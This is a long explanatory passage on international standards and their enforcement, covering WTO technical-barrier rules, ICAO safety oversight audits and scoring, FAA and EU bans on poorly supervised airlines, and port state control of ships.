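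The IEC also lists 2,101 client testing facilities, more than three times the number of testing laboratories. These typically belong to manufacturers, which test their own products there under the supervision of a laboratory or certification body. This saves time and expensive equipment, but good supervision is especially important because the company doing the testing wants the product to pass.

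Even if a laboratory tests a genuine phone honestly, the result is little evidence about the phone in the shop, which may be a counterfeit with the same model number and a forged label. The counterfeit has to follow the mobile standard well enough to make calls, but its maker can use a poor battery and charger and ignore the limits on radio emissions.

Mobile networks can block some counterfeit phones, because every handset has an identity number and an operator can refuse service if the number is missing or invalid. In 2012 Kenya's regulator had operators disconnect more than a million such phones. But a counterfeiter can copy a valid number, and a charger has no number that a network could check. The island therefore still needs someone to buy samples from shops and send a few of them to a laboratory.

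### What WTO rules require

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade has bound members of the World Trade Organization since 1995. When a government needs a technical regulation, Article 2.4 requires it to use the relevant international standard as a basis, if one exists or is nearly complete. The government may depart from all or part of the standard where it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Under Article 2.2, legitimate aims include national security, safety, health, protecting the environment and preventing deception. An island's government could justify an additional test for chargers if salty air corrodes them.

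Under Article 2.5, if a regulation serves one of the aims named in Article 2.2 and follows the international standard, the WTO presumes that it does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that objects has to show otherwise. A government with few trade lawyers can therefore protect itself by copying the IEC's text.

Other articles deal with testing and with the position of developing countries:

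| Article | Provision |
|---|---|
| 5.4 | Governments base their procedures for testing and certification on international guides, with exceptions similar to those for regulations. |
| 6.1 | They accept other members' test results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that these give equivalent assurance. |
| 11 | Members advise others on request, and give technical assistance on terms that both sides agree. |
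| 12.3 | Members take account of developing countries' needs, so that new rules don't create unnecessary obstacles to their exports. |
| 12.4 | Nobody should expect developing countries to base their rules on international standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs. |
| 12.8 | The WTO's committee on technical barriers can give a developing country a temporary exemption from some or all of its obligations. |

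Article 12.4 could cover a government that wants simpler rules for small producers. Article 11 is weaker than it looks, because it sets no amount of assistance and the donor has to agree to the terms.

The agreement restricts how governments regulate, but does not require them to regulate. The island would not violate Article 2.4 if it had no charger regulation, or if it wrote the IEC standard into law and never inspected a shop. The WTO rules therefore push countries towards formal adoption and give them little reason to go further.

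There is some evidence of this push. The number of developing countries in ISO rose sharply in 1993, which the World Bank attributes to the expected creation of the WTO. The IEC reports that African governments have since adapted the WTO rules for their continental free trade area. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock's account of imitation would predict more memberships and legal texts around a trade deal, but these would also appear if governments sincerely wanted to export more. This evidence therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

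Developing countries can use WTO rules against rich ones. Peru challenged a European regulation that allowed only one species of fish, common in European waters, to be sold as preserved sardines. An international food standard allowed Peru's species to be sold as sardines if the name included a qualifying word, such as "Pacific". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the European Union should have based its regulation on that standard. However, Peru had a large fishing industry and a government able to argue the case, while an exporter in a very small state may have neither.

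Poor countries often follow international standards more closely than rich ones. The World Bank found that low- and lower-middle-income countries usually copy the international limits for pesticide residues in food, which come under a separate WTO agreement, while high-income countries tend to set stricter ones. This may be because richer consumers want more safety, but the Bank also sees signs that some governments tighten limits to protect their own farmers.

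### Do harmonised standards help exporters?

Exports could give a country a strong reason to adopt international standards, but only if its customers use the same ones. Czubala, Shepherd and Wilson (2009) tested this in *Help or Hindrance* with African textile and clothing exports to the European Union. They built a database of EU product standards and separated those that matched ISO standards from those that did not.

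The study then used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. Many African countries sell none of a given product to a given European country, and leaving out these cases could distort the result. The model therefore estimates separately whether two countries trade a product and how much they trade. EU standards that differed from ISO's reduced African exports. Standards that matched ISO's restricted trade less, which does not mean that they increased exports.

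The study cannot fully show that harmonisation was the cause. The EU did not choose at random which standards to align with ISO's, and it may have aligned standards for products that were already easy to trade. The study also covers only one industry, in which exporters compete heavily on price.

Later research broadly agrees. The World Bank's review of the evidence concludes that new standards and regulations abroad generally reduce developing countries' exports, unless the importing countries use international standards or recognise one another's. Labelling rules are one exception, since they can help an unfamiliar producer prove its quality. The Bank compares estimates from eight studies, but averaging them would not make sense because some only record whether a regulation exists, while others convert it into an equivalent tariff.

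The problem has grown. Technical measures covered less than 15 percent of world trade in the late 1990s and nearly 90 percent by the 2020s. Three decades ago, an exporter had to meet an average of two technical regulations to enter a foreign market. The average is now nine, and a typical high-income market has more than twelve. In 2001, the EU's rules had almost no overlap with those of low- and middle-income countries. The gap has since narrowed, but faster for rich countries than for poor ones.

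These costs are hardest for small firms to bear. A textile manufacturer in Pakistan told the World Bank that it spends about US$75,000 a year on 15 sustainability standards and labels that foreign buyers require, or about US$5,000 each, although many of the standards cover similar points. A small workshop cannot spread this cost over millions of garments as a large factory can. The Bank finds that strict food rules push small and medium-sized firms in developing countries out of export markets altogether. Other exporters sell to less demanding customers. Burundi exports most of its rubber to Peru, while Mexico's goes mainly to China, the United States and the EU.

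Firms that adopt standards often benefit. Of six findings on exports in the Bank's review, four were positive and two showed no significant effect. But better-run firms are more likely to seek certification, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms would exaggerate the benefit.

Cheaper and faster testing could help more small firms export. TradeMark Africa, which supports African trade, reports that where it had helped, the average time for conformity assessment fell from seven months in 2017 to four in 2023, and median compliance costs fell by more than half. These are its own figures and have no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. It also counts nearly 2,000 harmonised regional standards, but these save an exporter money only if the buyer's country accepts the exporter's certificate.

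Success in exporting may do little for consumers at home. A factory can make one line of products to European standards and a cheaper one for local shops. The World Bank notes that countries typically export higher-quality goods than they sell domestically. If the island began exporting chargers, a European buyer would make sure the exported ones had enough insulation, but somebody on the island would still have to check the ones sold locally.

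## What changes when every state is audited against binding standards?

A foreign test certificate is evidence about a charger, but it doesn't show whether the island's own officials ever inspect a shop. In aviation, outsiders check the officials too. Since 1999, ICAO has audited almost every government's ability to license, inspect and correct its airlines, airports and air traffic controllers, and each state gets a score.

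### Why ICAO stopped relying on states to report their own differences

ICAO's Council, a body of 36 elected states, adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. They take effect unless a majority of all ICAO members object. A state whose practice differs from an amended standard has sixty days to notify ICAO, which tells the other members. If the island's runway has a shorter safety area than the standard requires, for example, foreign airlines can find out and decide whether to land there.

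Lawyers disagree about whether a standard is really binding if a state may reject it as impracticable. Blumenkron (2009), in *Implications of Transparency in the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight*, a law thesis at McGill University, argues that it hardly can be. In practice, states failing to report differences was a bigger problem than states rejecting standards. If a state notifies no differences from a standard, others will assume that it complies, but it may have nobody to read each amendment and compare it with national law.

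In 1953 ICAO's Assembly noted that it lacked positive evidence that states were implementing the standards, and in 1989 one of its committees described states' failure to report where their practices differed from the standards as serious. In 1994 ICAO began to assess states that asked for it, and kept the results strictly confidential. According to Blumenkron, the 45 assessments revealed an alarming gap between what governments had reported and what they did. These states had volunteered, so the gap may well have been wider among the others.

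The heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal in 1997 and backed regular, mandatory audits of every ICAO member state. ICAO's Assembly agreed unanimously in 1998, and the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme started on 1 January 1999. The first audits covered only personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. In 2005 ICAO extended them to all its safety-related standards. Since 2013 it has also used an online system to collect information from states between audits, which helps it decide which states to visit next.

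### How an audit works

Imagine that the island has one airport, one airline with two small propeller aircraft, and a civil aviation authority with nine staff. ICAO's auditors look for eight "critical elements" of safety oversight:

1. **Primary legislation.** An aviation law gives inspectors access to the airline's aircraft, staff and records.
2. **Operating regulations.** Detailed national rules put ICAO's standards into effect.
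3. **State system and functions.** The authority has clear duties, enough staff and enough money.
4. **Qualified technical personnel.** The authority sets minimum qualifications for its inspectors, trains them and keeps records of the training.
5. **Guidance and tools.** Inspectors have up-to-date procedures, equipment and transport.
6. **Licensing and approval.** The authority checks that the airline meets the rules before it may fly.
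7. **Surveillance.** The authority keeps inspecting the airline afterwards.
8. **Resolution of safety issues.** When an inspector finds a fault, the authority makes sure that the airline corrects it, with penalties if necessary.

The first five elements give a state the means to supervise, and the last three cover the supervision itself. The first two elements roughly match legal force on the five levels of uptake, while surveillance and the resolution of safety issues match the top two.

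Auditors work through a standard set of "protocol questions". The 2020 edition, which ICAO used from 2022 to 2024, has 790. Each question belongs to one critical element and one of eight subject areas, such as aircraft operations or airports. Auditors mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. The island builds no aircraft, so questions on aircraft design and manufacture do not apply to it.

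The state has to supply evidence that it complies. If ICAO cannot get enough, it issues a finding and marks the audit question not satisfactory. The questions also cover more than the binding standards. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, a state can receive a finding for not applying ICAO's guidance material or the safety practices generally used in the industry.

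If the authority planned twelve inspections of the airline last year but its files contain only three reports, the auditors issue a finding in the surveillance category. The island draws up a corrective action plan, which might include hiring a second inspector and clearing the backlog by a set date. ICAO closes the finding only when the island has resolved every deficiency in it and ICAO has verified the evidence.

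ICAO can check a new law or written procedure from its headquarters, using documents the state sends. It normally has to send a team to see whether inspections take place, and it ran only 15 of these validation missions from 2022 to 2024. A state can therefore close a finding about a missing regulation more easily than one about missing inspections.

ICAO has too few staff to meet demand for this work, so it asks member states to nominate more auditors. It had 114 on its roster at the end of 2024. States had ten activities postponed during the three years. In the previous three years, the pandemic stopped all on-site work from March 2020 to November 2021, although ICAO did some of the work online, according to its *Report on Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach Results*. A state's score can therefore be several years out of date.

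### How ICAO calculates the score

The score is called effective implementation, or EI:

EI (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

ICAO calculates it for the whole audit, and separately for each critical element and subject area. Here is an invented result for the island, where 600 of the 790 questions apply:

| Critical elements | Applicable questions | Satisfactory | EI |
|---|---|---|---|
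| Legislation and regulations (1 and 2) | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| Authority, staff and guidance (3 to 5) | 210 | 147 | 70% |
| Licensing and approval (6) | 120 | 72 | 60% |
| Surveillance (7) | 70 | 21 | 30% |
| Resolution of safety issues (8) | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Total | 600 | 385 | 64% |

The island's overall score of 64 percent is not far below the world average, but the island fails most of the questions on whether anyone watches the airline after it gets its certificate. Its "implementation" score, which ICAO calculates from the last three elements alone, is 103 out of 240, or 43 percent.

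Every question counts equally. If the island wrote the regulations needed to satisfy its 15 remaining legal questions, its overall score would rise to 67 percent. Satisfying 15 more surveillance questions would raise the score by the same amount, but the island would have to pay inspectors every year. A government that mainly wanted a better score would start with the regulations. With these invented numbers, a state could reach 60 percent by satisfying every question in the first five elements and none in the last three.

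ICAO partly corrects for this with another score, which uses only "priority" questions that have a significant effect on operational safety. ICAO advises states with a low priority score to act urgently.

### Laws have improved more than enforcement

By the end of 2024, 159 of ICAO's 193 members had received at least one audit or similar activity under the system of continuous monitoring. Their average EI rose from 62.47 percent in 2014 to 68.67 percent in 2024. This table compares the world average with two of ICAO's seven regions, West and Central Africa, which has 24 states, and Europe and the North Atlantic, which has 56:

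| Critical element | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | West and Central Africa, 2014 | West and Central Africa, 2024 | Europe and North Atlantic, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary legislation | 73.9% | 78.3% | 67.9% | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Operating regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | 55.3% | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| State system and functions | 60.8% | 72.6% | 44.3% | 71.2% | 78.4% |
| Qualified technical personnel | 48.5% | 63.2% | 34.5% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
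| Guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% | 45.3% | 65.7% | 77.4% |
| Licensing and approval | 69.4% | 74.0% | 39.5% | 58.4% | 82.8% |
| Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | 34.5% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Resolution of safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% | 28.5% | 35.7% | 70.5% |

Worldwide, scores on the first five elements rose by an average of 9.6 points, compared with only 3.7 for the last three. Over ten years, West and Central Africa has nearly caught up with Europe and the North Atlantic on legislation and regulations, but it still scores only half as well on resolving safety issues.

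However, the African regions have improved in practice as well as on paper. West and Central Africa's surveillance score rose by 14 points, about three times the global gain. In Eastern and Southern Africa, the score for resolving safety issues rose from 24.0 to 37.6 percent, so enforcement can improve from a low base. In the region that covers North America, Central America and the Caribbean, the same score fell from 64.0 to 56.6 percent, and the legislation score fell too. ICAO does not explain these declines. A state's score can fall even if it repeals nothing, because ICAO keeps amending its standards and national rules go out of date.

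Countries that borrow their rules are at particular risk of letting them go out of date. ICAO found that legislation had improved in states that adopted or adapted regulations from elsewhere, but that 35 percent of these states had no thorough process for updating the regulations when ICAO's standards changed. A state that copies regulations still needs someone to track later amendments.

### Why surveillance and enforcement lag behind

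ICAO calls the difficulty of securing enough staff the main obstacle to effective oversight. In 45 percent of states, the government does not ensure that its aviation or accident investigation authority can attract and keep enough qualified technical staff, who can often earn more in industry or even elsewhere in government. About 35 percent have no effective way to ensure that their safety authorities have enough money. Only 40 percent have a proper training programme for airworthiness inspectors.

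These figures fit Chayes and Chayes's view that states fall short mainly because they lack capacity. Scores for qualified personnel rose more than any others worldwide, so surveillance might improve once the new inspectors have some experience. But the personnel scores cover qualification requirements, training and records, not the number of inspectors, so a small authority could satisfy many of the questions with only one inspector.

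Limited capacity doesn't explain every failure. About 40 percent of states have no working procedure for escalating penalties, such as fines, restrictions and suspensions, against an airline that doesn't correct its faults. In air navigation, which includes air traffic control, 49 percent have no real power to make the service provider fix safety problems. ICAO notes that supervising air traffic controllers is harder when the regulator and the service provider have the same management. More training won't help an inspector who would have to penalise her own boss. A government may also be reluctant to ground the only airline that serves its island. Downs and his colleagues would expect this kind of rule to fail if nobody loses anything by ignoring it.

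There is also some evidence of imitation. In air navigation, ICAO found that authorities often write technical guidance that mirrors the audit questions, even though inspectors need checklists that explain what to verify and how. Such a manual might say that "the inspector shall ensure effective surveillance of radar maintenance", which repeats the auditor's question without telling the inspector what to look at. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock would recognise this as copying the form of a working organisation. ICAO does not say how many states do this, so it is hard to know how much the practice affects the scores.

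Accident investigation had the lowest score of any subject area, at 56.1 percent. Fewer than a quarter of states have a comprehensive training programme for investigators, and only 44 percent have an independent investigation authority. This is partly because a small state may go many years without a serious accident, so a full-time team would have little to do. ICAO accepts that a state may keep a staff of one to three people if another state or a regional organisation carries out its investigations.

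### Did the audits cause the improvement?

ICAO also compared successive audits of the same state between 2014 and 2024. The score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39 cases, by an average of 15.3. The overall average was a gain of 4.9 points. ICAO concludes that states tend to improve with each new audit and that this indicates the programme has a positive effect.

The evidence for this is weak. In 44 percent of cases, the state scored lower on its second audit. The changes were often very large, with 26 scores rising and 21 falling by 15 points or more. Some of these changes must be real, because an authority with nine staff can lose much of its expertise if two people resign. But others could come from differences between audit teams or between editions of the questions.

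Changes to the audit questions make scores harder to compare over time. ICAO recalculates every state's EI after it amends the questions, and says that the effect varies from state to state. The rise from 62.47 to 68.67 percent may therefore reflect changes in the questions as well as changes in oversight. The 2024 edition, for use in audits from July 2025, makes a larger change by adding a separate subject area on national safety programmes, so scores from before and after that date will be harder to compare.

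The timing of ICAO's visits may also affect the average. A state that thinks it has improved can ask ICAO to validate its progress, and ICAO considers documented progress when choosing which states to visit. A state that has lost half its inspectors has no reason to request a visit. ICAO's risk-based planning should catch some of these states, but improvements probably still reach the database sooner than declines.

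The audits have missed some of the states with the least capacity. By the end of 2024, ICAO had never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen, and had audited Afghanistan and Iraq only from documents. Most of these states are very small or have been through war, so the world average is probably a little too high. Coverage has improved since the end of 2010, when 13 members had not been audited, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. Even then, airlines from audited states accounted for 99 percent of world air traffic. The gaps therefore matter little to most passengers, but they make it harder to learn how audits work in the weakest states.

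We would need a comparison group to show that audits improve oversight, but a universal programme leaves almost no state unaudited. The best opportunity for a comparison was probably between 1999 and 2004, when some states had their first audit several years before others. If audits work, the states audited early should have improved sooner. ICAO had no comparable scores for the states still waiting, however, so researchers would need another measure, such as the number of inspectors or accidents.

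Unlike the ITU's survey, the audits show what needs fixing. ICAO has audited 187 states and can identify which have no surveillance programme. A donor can use this information to decide to pay for inspectors in a country that already has good laws. The average score does not show whether governments and donors use the findings this way.

### Do better scores mean fewer accidents?

Effective implementation (EI) measures a government's ability to supervise aviation. *1.001 Effective implementation (EI)*, an entry in ICAO's catalogue of indicators, also treats it as an indication of how far a state complies with ICAO's provisions. Neither supervision nor compliance is the same as safety. A good airline can fly safely from a state with poor oversight, because its insurers, foreign partners and pilots all want it to.

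In its latest report, ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents each year with a projection that applies the lowest annual accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to the growing traffic since then. Actual accidents fell while the projected number rose. ICAO credits the launch of the audits along with other factors, including better technology and growing concern about safety.

This comparison cannot separate the effect of the audits from that of everything else that changed. The projection assumes that without the audits and the other measures, flying would never have become safer than in the best year before 1999. But airlines were replacing old aircraft anyway, and around the same time many installed better systems to warn pilots of high ground ahead. Accidents would probably have fallen below the projection even without ICAO's audits. The chart also combines accidents from all countries, so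 it doesn't show whether they fell more where oversight improved.

ICAO has also said, in a report quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, that EI "was shown to correlate with accident rates". Independent tests of this are hard to find. The correlation is plausible, but it could easily have another cause. Rich countries tend to have newer aircraft, better airports and more experienced crews, and they can pay more inspectors. Their accident rates would be lower and their scores higher even if inspections prevented no accidents.

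A better study would follow states over time and test whether accidents became rarer after their surveillance scores rose, compared with states whose scores fell. It could start with ICAO's 50 gains and 39 losses. The main difficulty is that fatal accidents are rare. The island's airline might have none in thirty years whether its oversight was good or bad, so researchers would have to combine data from many small states or count less serious incidents. But states with weak oversight also tend to record incidents poorly, and a state that improves its reporting may appear to become less safe.

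### Does the score mostly reflect how well a country is governed?

An aviation authority recruits from the same labour market as the rest of the government, and often must follow the same pay scales and buying rules. If these work badly, auditing the authority might not change much. *Governance and effectiveness in aviation safety oversight* (2026), a peer-reviewed study in *Transportation Research Interdisciplinary Perspectives*, tested whether states with better public administration have higher EI scores.

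The study used two of the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which rate countries. Government effectiveness covers the quality of public services and the civil service, and regulatory quality covers how well a government makes and carries out policies for the private sector. The study used structural equation modelling, which first checks whether several measurements reflect a single underlying quality, such as government effectiveness, and then estimates how strongly that quality is related to the outcome. The results supported a link between governance and EI, particularly for government effectiveness.

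This helps explain why laws improve before surveillance, which needs salaries, vehicles and managers every year. It also suggests that ICAO should expect less from a corrective action plan if the rest of the government works poorly.

But the study does not show that better government causes better oversight. Wealth could improve both, and a government that cares about aviation safety may also care about public services in general. The governance ratings also rely heavily on the opinions of experts, businesses and households, who may rate a government more highly partly because the country is rich. And the study compares countries with each other, so we can't use it to estimate how much a particular state would gain by reforming its civil service. Average scores in West and Central Africa rose a great deal in ten years, and the region's governments probably did not improve as quickly. A well-funded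 aviation authority can probably do much better than the rest of its government, at least for a while.

### What publication adds

ICAO cannot fine a state or close its airports. Under the Chicago Convention, its Council can report an infraction to the other members, but the treaty sets no penalty. ICAO has therefore relied increasingly on publishing its audit results. These were confidential at first, to build trust with the states. By 2009 ICAO was posting results on its public website and giving the full reports to all its members. Anyone can now use ICAO's online viewer to compare a state's latest scores with the world average. Because the viewer shows scores by subject area, such as airworthiness or airports, it is hard for the public to spot a state like the imaginary island, which has excellent laws but few inspections.

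Blumenkron describes publishing audit results as "quasi-enforcement", because other governments can act on what they learn, and argues that it has improved compliance. Publication gives a government a reason to care about its results even if it has little interest in oversight for its own sake. But a public score also makes it more tempting to start with the findings that are easiest to fix. ICAO moved to publication while it was also expanding the audits, so the effects of the two changes are difficult to separate.

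For the most serious cases, ICAO has a separate warning called a Significant Safety Concern, introduced between 2005 and 2008. It might issue one if the island had given its airline a certificate without checking that the aircraft were fit to fly. According to ICAO, the warning means that the state is not providing enough oversight to ensure that operators follow the standards, but not necessarily that a particular airline or airport is unsafe. The state must report regularly on its progress, and ICAO sends the details to all members so that they can take any action they think necessary, such as restricting flights.

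Passengers and foreign regulators may not distinguish between a state and its airlines, so a careful airline can suffer because its government is careless. This may be unfair, but it also gives the airline a good reason to lobby for better inspectors.

The IMO uses a similar approach in shipping, but publishes less. It began with voluntary audits in 2006 and made them compulsory for its member states in 2016. Auditors check how well a state carries out its duties under the main shipping treaties, for ships that fly its flag and for those that visit its ports and coast. The state then prepares a corrective action plan, as in aviation. But the IMO does not publish a percentage score for each state, and the summaries of findings it circulates leave out the states' names. A foreign aviation regulator can look up the island's scores in a few minutes, but a port inspector who wants to know whether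 the island supervises its ships properly has to rely mainly on the condition of the ships that arrive.

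## What happens when other states refuse poorly supervised operators?

ICAO can publish the island's poor surveillance score, but it can't ground the island's airline. Other governments can bar the airline from their airports. Under Article 6 of the Chicago Convention, a scheduled airline needs a country's permission to fly there, and the country may attach conditions. The United States and the European Union use this power against airlines whose home states they consider poor supervisors. Ports do something similar with ships. Downs and his colleagues would expect these penalties to work better than training.

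### Why the United States began to rate other governments

On 25 January 1990, an Avianca airliner from Colombia ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York, and 73 people died. American investigators put most of the blame on the crew, who never declared a fuel emergency. But the crash also drew attention to other foreign airlines. The United States had been accepting a licence from an airline's government as evidence that the airline was safe, without checking how well that government supervised it.

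The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began visiting foreign aviation authorities in 1991. By late 1992 it had assessed 15 countries and nine had failed, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1992), a report by congressional auditors. The problems included authorities with no inspectors and countries with no aviation regulations.

At first, the FAA used its findings only to keep out new airlines. Those already flying to the United States could continue, partly because officials thought it unfair to stop an airline with an established safety record, and partly because foreign governments might retaliate against American airlines. The FAA promised to inspect these airlines more often, but the GAO found that its inspectors mostly looked at aircraft markings, licences and certificates. In three cases the FAA learned of foreign aircraft with serious structural problems, including one with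 many parts held together only by adhesive metal tape. The FAA later found that the government responsible for one of the three airlines met international standards, so a government can pass the assessment while one of its airlines is dangerous.

### What a downgrade stops

The FAA formally established the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) programme in August 1992. It now rates countries Category 1 if they meet ICAO's standards for supervising airlines and Category 2 if they do not. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a small team, including a lawyer and specialists in operations and maintenance, typically spends a week with the country's aviation authority. The team checks the same eight critical elements as ICAO's audits, but only for personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness.

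The main difference is the scoring. A country that fails even one element goes into Category 2, so good laws can't make up for missing inspections, whereas in ICAO's percentage score they can.

| | Category 1 | Category 2, airlines already flying to the US | Category 2, no airlines flying there yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights with the airline's own aircraft | May expand, with US approval | May continue at the current level, under closer FAA inspection | May not start |
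| New flights with an aircraft and crew leased from a properly supervised airline | Allowed, with US approval | Allowed, with US approval | Allowed, with US approval |
| Code-sharing with US airlines | Allowed, with US approval | Must stop | May not start |

In code-sharing, one airline sells seats on another's flight under its own flight number. A passenger in Ohio can then buy a single ticket to a small town in Mexico and take a Mexican airline for the last part of the journey. If the arrangement ends, the Mexican airline loses passengers and its American partner loses sales.

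Suppose the island's airline wants to start flying to Miami. The FAA visits and finds the same missing inspections as ICAO's auditors. It puts the island in Category 2, so the airline cannot start the route with its own aircraft. The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2000) would still allow the airline to lease an aircraft and crew from an airline in a Category 1 country, because another authority would then supervise the flights. But the lease would be expensive, and the island's own inspectors would gain little experience.

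The island can't avoid a bad rating by refusing the visit. An FAA official quoted in *Delving into IOSA* (Rosenkrans, 2011) said that a country with an aviation safety agreement with the United States automatically goes into Category 2 if it doesn't admit inspectors within 60 days of being notified.

### How the EU's list differs

The EU created its Air Safety List after a charter flight from Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, crashed in 2004, killing 148 people, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already banned the airline, but the passengers had no easy way to know this. The EU published its first common list in 2006.

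The American programme rates governments, while the EU can ban a single airline, every airline certified in a state, or all but certain aircraft in an airline's fleet. In June 2025, for example, it banned all airlines certified in Suriname and Tanzania. An EU ban stops existing flights, while an American downgrade mostly holds them at their current level. The EU also bans airlines that have never flown to Europe, so that European travellers can avoid them elsewhere.

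The two systems also use different evidence. *Disappearing Act* (Pierobon, 2014) reports that the EU's committee of aviation safety experts considers both ICAO's audits and inspections of foreign aircraft at European airports. These inspections can reveal a bad airline from a well-run state. But Silvano Manera, a former head of Italy's aviation authority, told Pierobon that the EU bans some airlines because their home state cannot supervise them, usually for lack of staff, even though the airlines have passed the industry's own safety audit.

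### Mexico's 28 months in Category 2

The FAA reassessed Mexico's aviation authority, AFAC, between October 2020 and February 2021. Mexico had lost Category 1 once before, in 2010, but regained it within months. This time the government brought in international safety specialists and later claimed they had helped it deal fully with the FAA's findings, according to Aviacionline's *El gobierno mexicano responde a la FAA* (2021). The government also changed Mexico's aviation law in May 2021. Holland & Knight's *Mexico Updates Civil Aviation Law After U.S. Audit* (2021) explains that the audit had found differences between Mexican law and international standards on permits, licences and other matters.

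These changes did not prevent the downgrade, which the FAA announced on 25 May 2021. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021) refers to several areas of non-compliance without listing them. Press reports disagree about the number of problems. Aviacionaldía (2022) gives at least 28, while Airways' *FAA Returns Mexico to Highest Safety Category* gives 12. Aviacionline reports that shortages of staff and resources accounted for more than half of the findings.

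Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, while American airlines were free to expand. Aeroméxico could not use newly delivered aircraft on its U.S. routes, and Volaris had to postpone new U.S. routes, according to Skift.

The FAA signed technical assistance agreements with AFAC and sent experts to Mexico several times. By mid-2022 it had reviewed Mexico seven times without restoring the rating, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety*. Near the end of the process, El Quintana Roo reported that two of the eight areas under review, accident investigation and aviation medicine, remained open. In aviation medicine, the auditors could not see how Mexico's newly passed laws would work in practice. Mexico regained Category 1 on 14 September 2023. Airways lists better aircraft inspections and medical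 checks for pilots among the improvements.

The downgrade was probably expensive, but its exact cost is unknown. Aviacionaldía's *Mexican airlines lost $460 million due to downgrading of category* (2022) cites a tourism industry study that estimated the airlines' losses at 9.2 billion pesos, or about US$460 million, by August 2022. A year later, the head of Mexico's air transport chamber, speaking for the airlines, told Skift that the total was over a billion dollars. The airlines had an interest in a high estimate.

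The pandemic makes these losses hard to check. Argus' *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023) found that Mexican airlines' share of the market between the two countries fell from 32 percent before the downgrade to about 27 percent in the first half of 2023. But according to Aviacionaldía, their share of all Mexico's international traffic had already fallen before the downgrade, from 31.8 percent in the first four months of 2019 to 22.3 percent in the same months of 2021. A year later it had risen to 24.6 percent. The downgrade may have slowed this recovery, but it came too late to explain the original drop.

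Regaining Category 1 may not have fixed Mexico's shortage of inspectors. According to Aviacionline, a government report covering 2018 to 2024 found that AFAC had carried out only 24 of the 106 inspections it had planned over the last two years, and had cancelled or postponed the rest because it lacked staff and money. Those two years probably overlap with the period in which Mexico regained the rating.

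The FAA reassessed Mexico in August 2026. It reviewed 339 items and made 21 observations, according to La Razón's *Auditoría de FAA arroja 21 observaciones de seguridad* (2026). The observations concern out-of-date rules and manuals, as well as inspection programmes, training and staff. The FAA plans to check on progress in December and announce the result in February 2027. A 6 percent failure rate would be an excellent result in an ICAO audit, but Mexico could still lose its rating if the failures leave one critical element unmet.

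### Why Bangladesh has stayed out for longer

Bangladesh was in Category 2 in December 2010, when the World Bank still classed it as a low-income country. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) shows it in Category 2 again in April 2025.

One explanation is that Bangladesh was poorer and had more to fix. But India was also a lower-middle-income country when the FAA downgraded it in January 2014, and it recovered in about 15 months. The FAA had found 33 problem areas, mostly in staffing and training, and Pierobon reports that India's regulator then hired 75 inspectors.

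India's airlines also had more to lose than Bangladesh's. Air India was already flying to the United States, and the downgrade stopped it from expanding. Bangladesh's national airline, Biman, had ended its New York service in 2006, so Category 2 prevented it from returning but took away no existing passengers. Mexico had even more at stake than India, with several airlines competing in a huge market next door. Incentives seem to explain part of the difference, but three countries are far too few to separate the effect of incentives from the effects of size, wealth and quality of government.

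The Democratic Republic of the Congo is a more extreme case. In 2006 the EU banned nearly all the country's airlines, and Congolese airlines were still on its ban list in June 2025. Most of their passengers travel within the country, often between cities not connected by a usable road, so the airlines lose few customers to an EU ban. The government would have to pay for better oversight from a very small budget.

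India also shows what exclusion can add to an audit. In December 2012, ICAO issued two Significant Safety Concerns about Indian oversight. It accepted India's corrections in August 2013, according to ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026). The FAA assessed India the following month and found the 33 problem areas. The two reviews examined different things, so ICAO was not necessarily wrong to accept the corrections. But India still had too few inspectors after resolving the most urgent concerns, and it hired them in large numbers only after the FAA's visit.

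### How ports inspect foreign ships

In shipping, port states inspect foreign ships directly, under a system called port state control. An inspector boards the ship and checks its certificates, its condition and its crew's qualifications. If there are clear grounds to think the ship doesn't match its papers, the inspector looks more closely, for example by testing the fire pumps or asking the crew to lower a lifeboat. If the ship is too dangerous to sail, the port state detains it until the owner fixes the problem.

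The main shipping conventions also require ports to give ships from non-member states no better treatment than those from members. A state therefore can't protect its ships from inspection by refusing to ratify.

A single strict port would mainly drive bad ships to its neighbours, so countries coordinate. The first regional agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, dates from 1982 and covers European waters and the North Atlantic. There are now nine such agreements, and the US Coast Guard runs its own system. Members share inspection results, which helps them avoid repeatedly inspecting good ships and concentrate on bad ones.

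The Paris group also publishes the performance of each flag, meaning the state where a ship is registered. Its long-standing method treats a detention rate of 7 percent as normal, then allows for chance. If inspectors carry out N inspections of a flag's ships over three years, the limits are:

Upper limit = 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

Lower limit = 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

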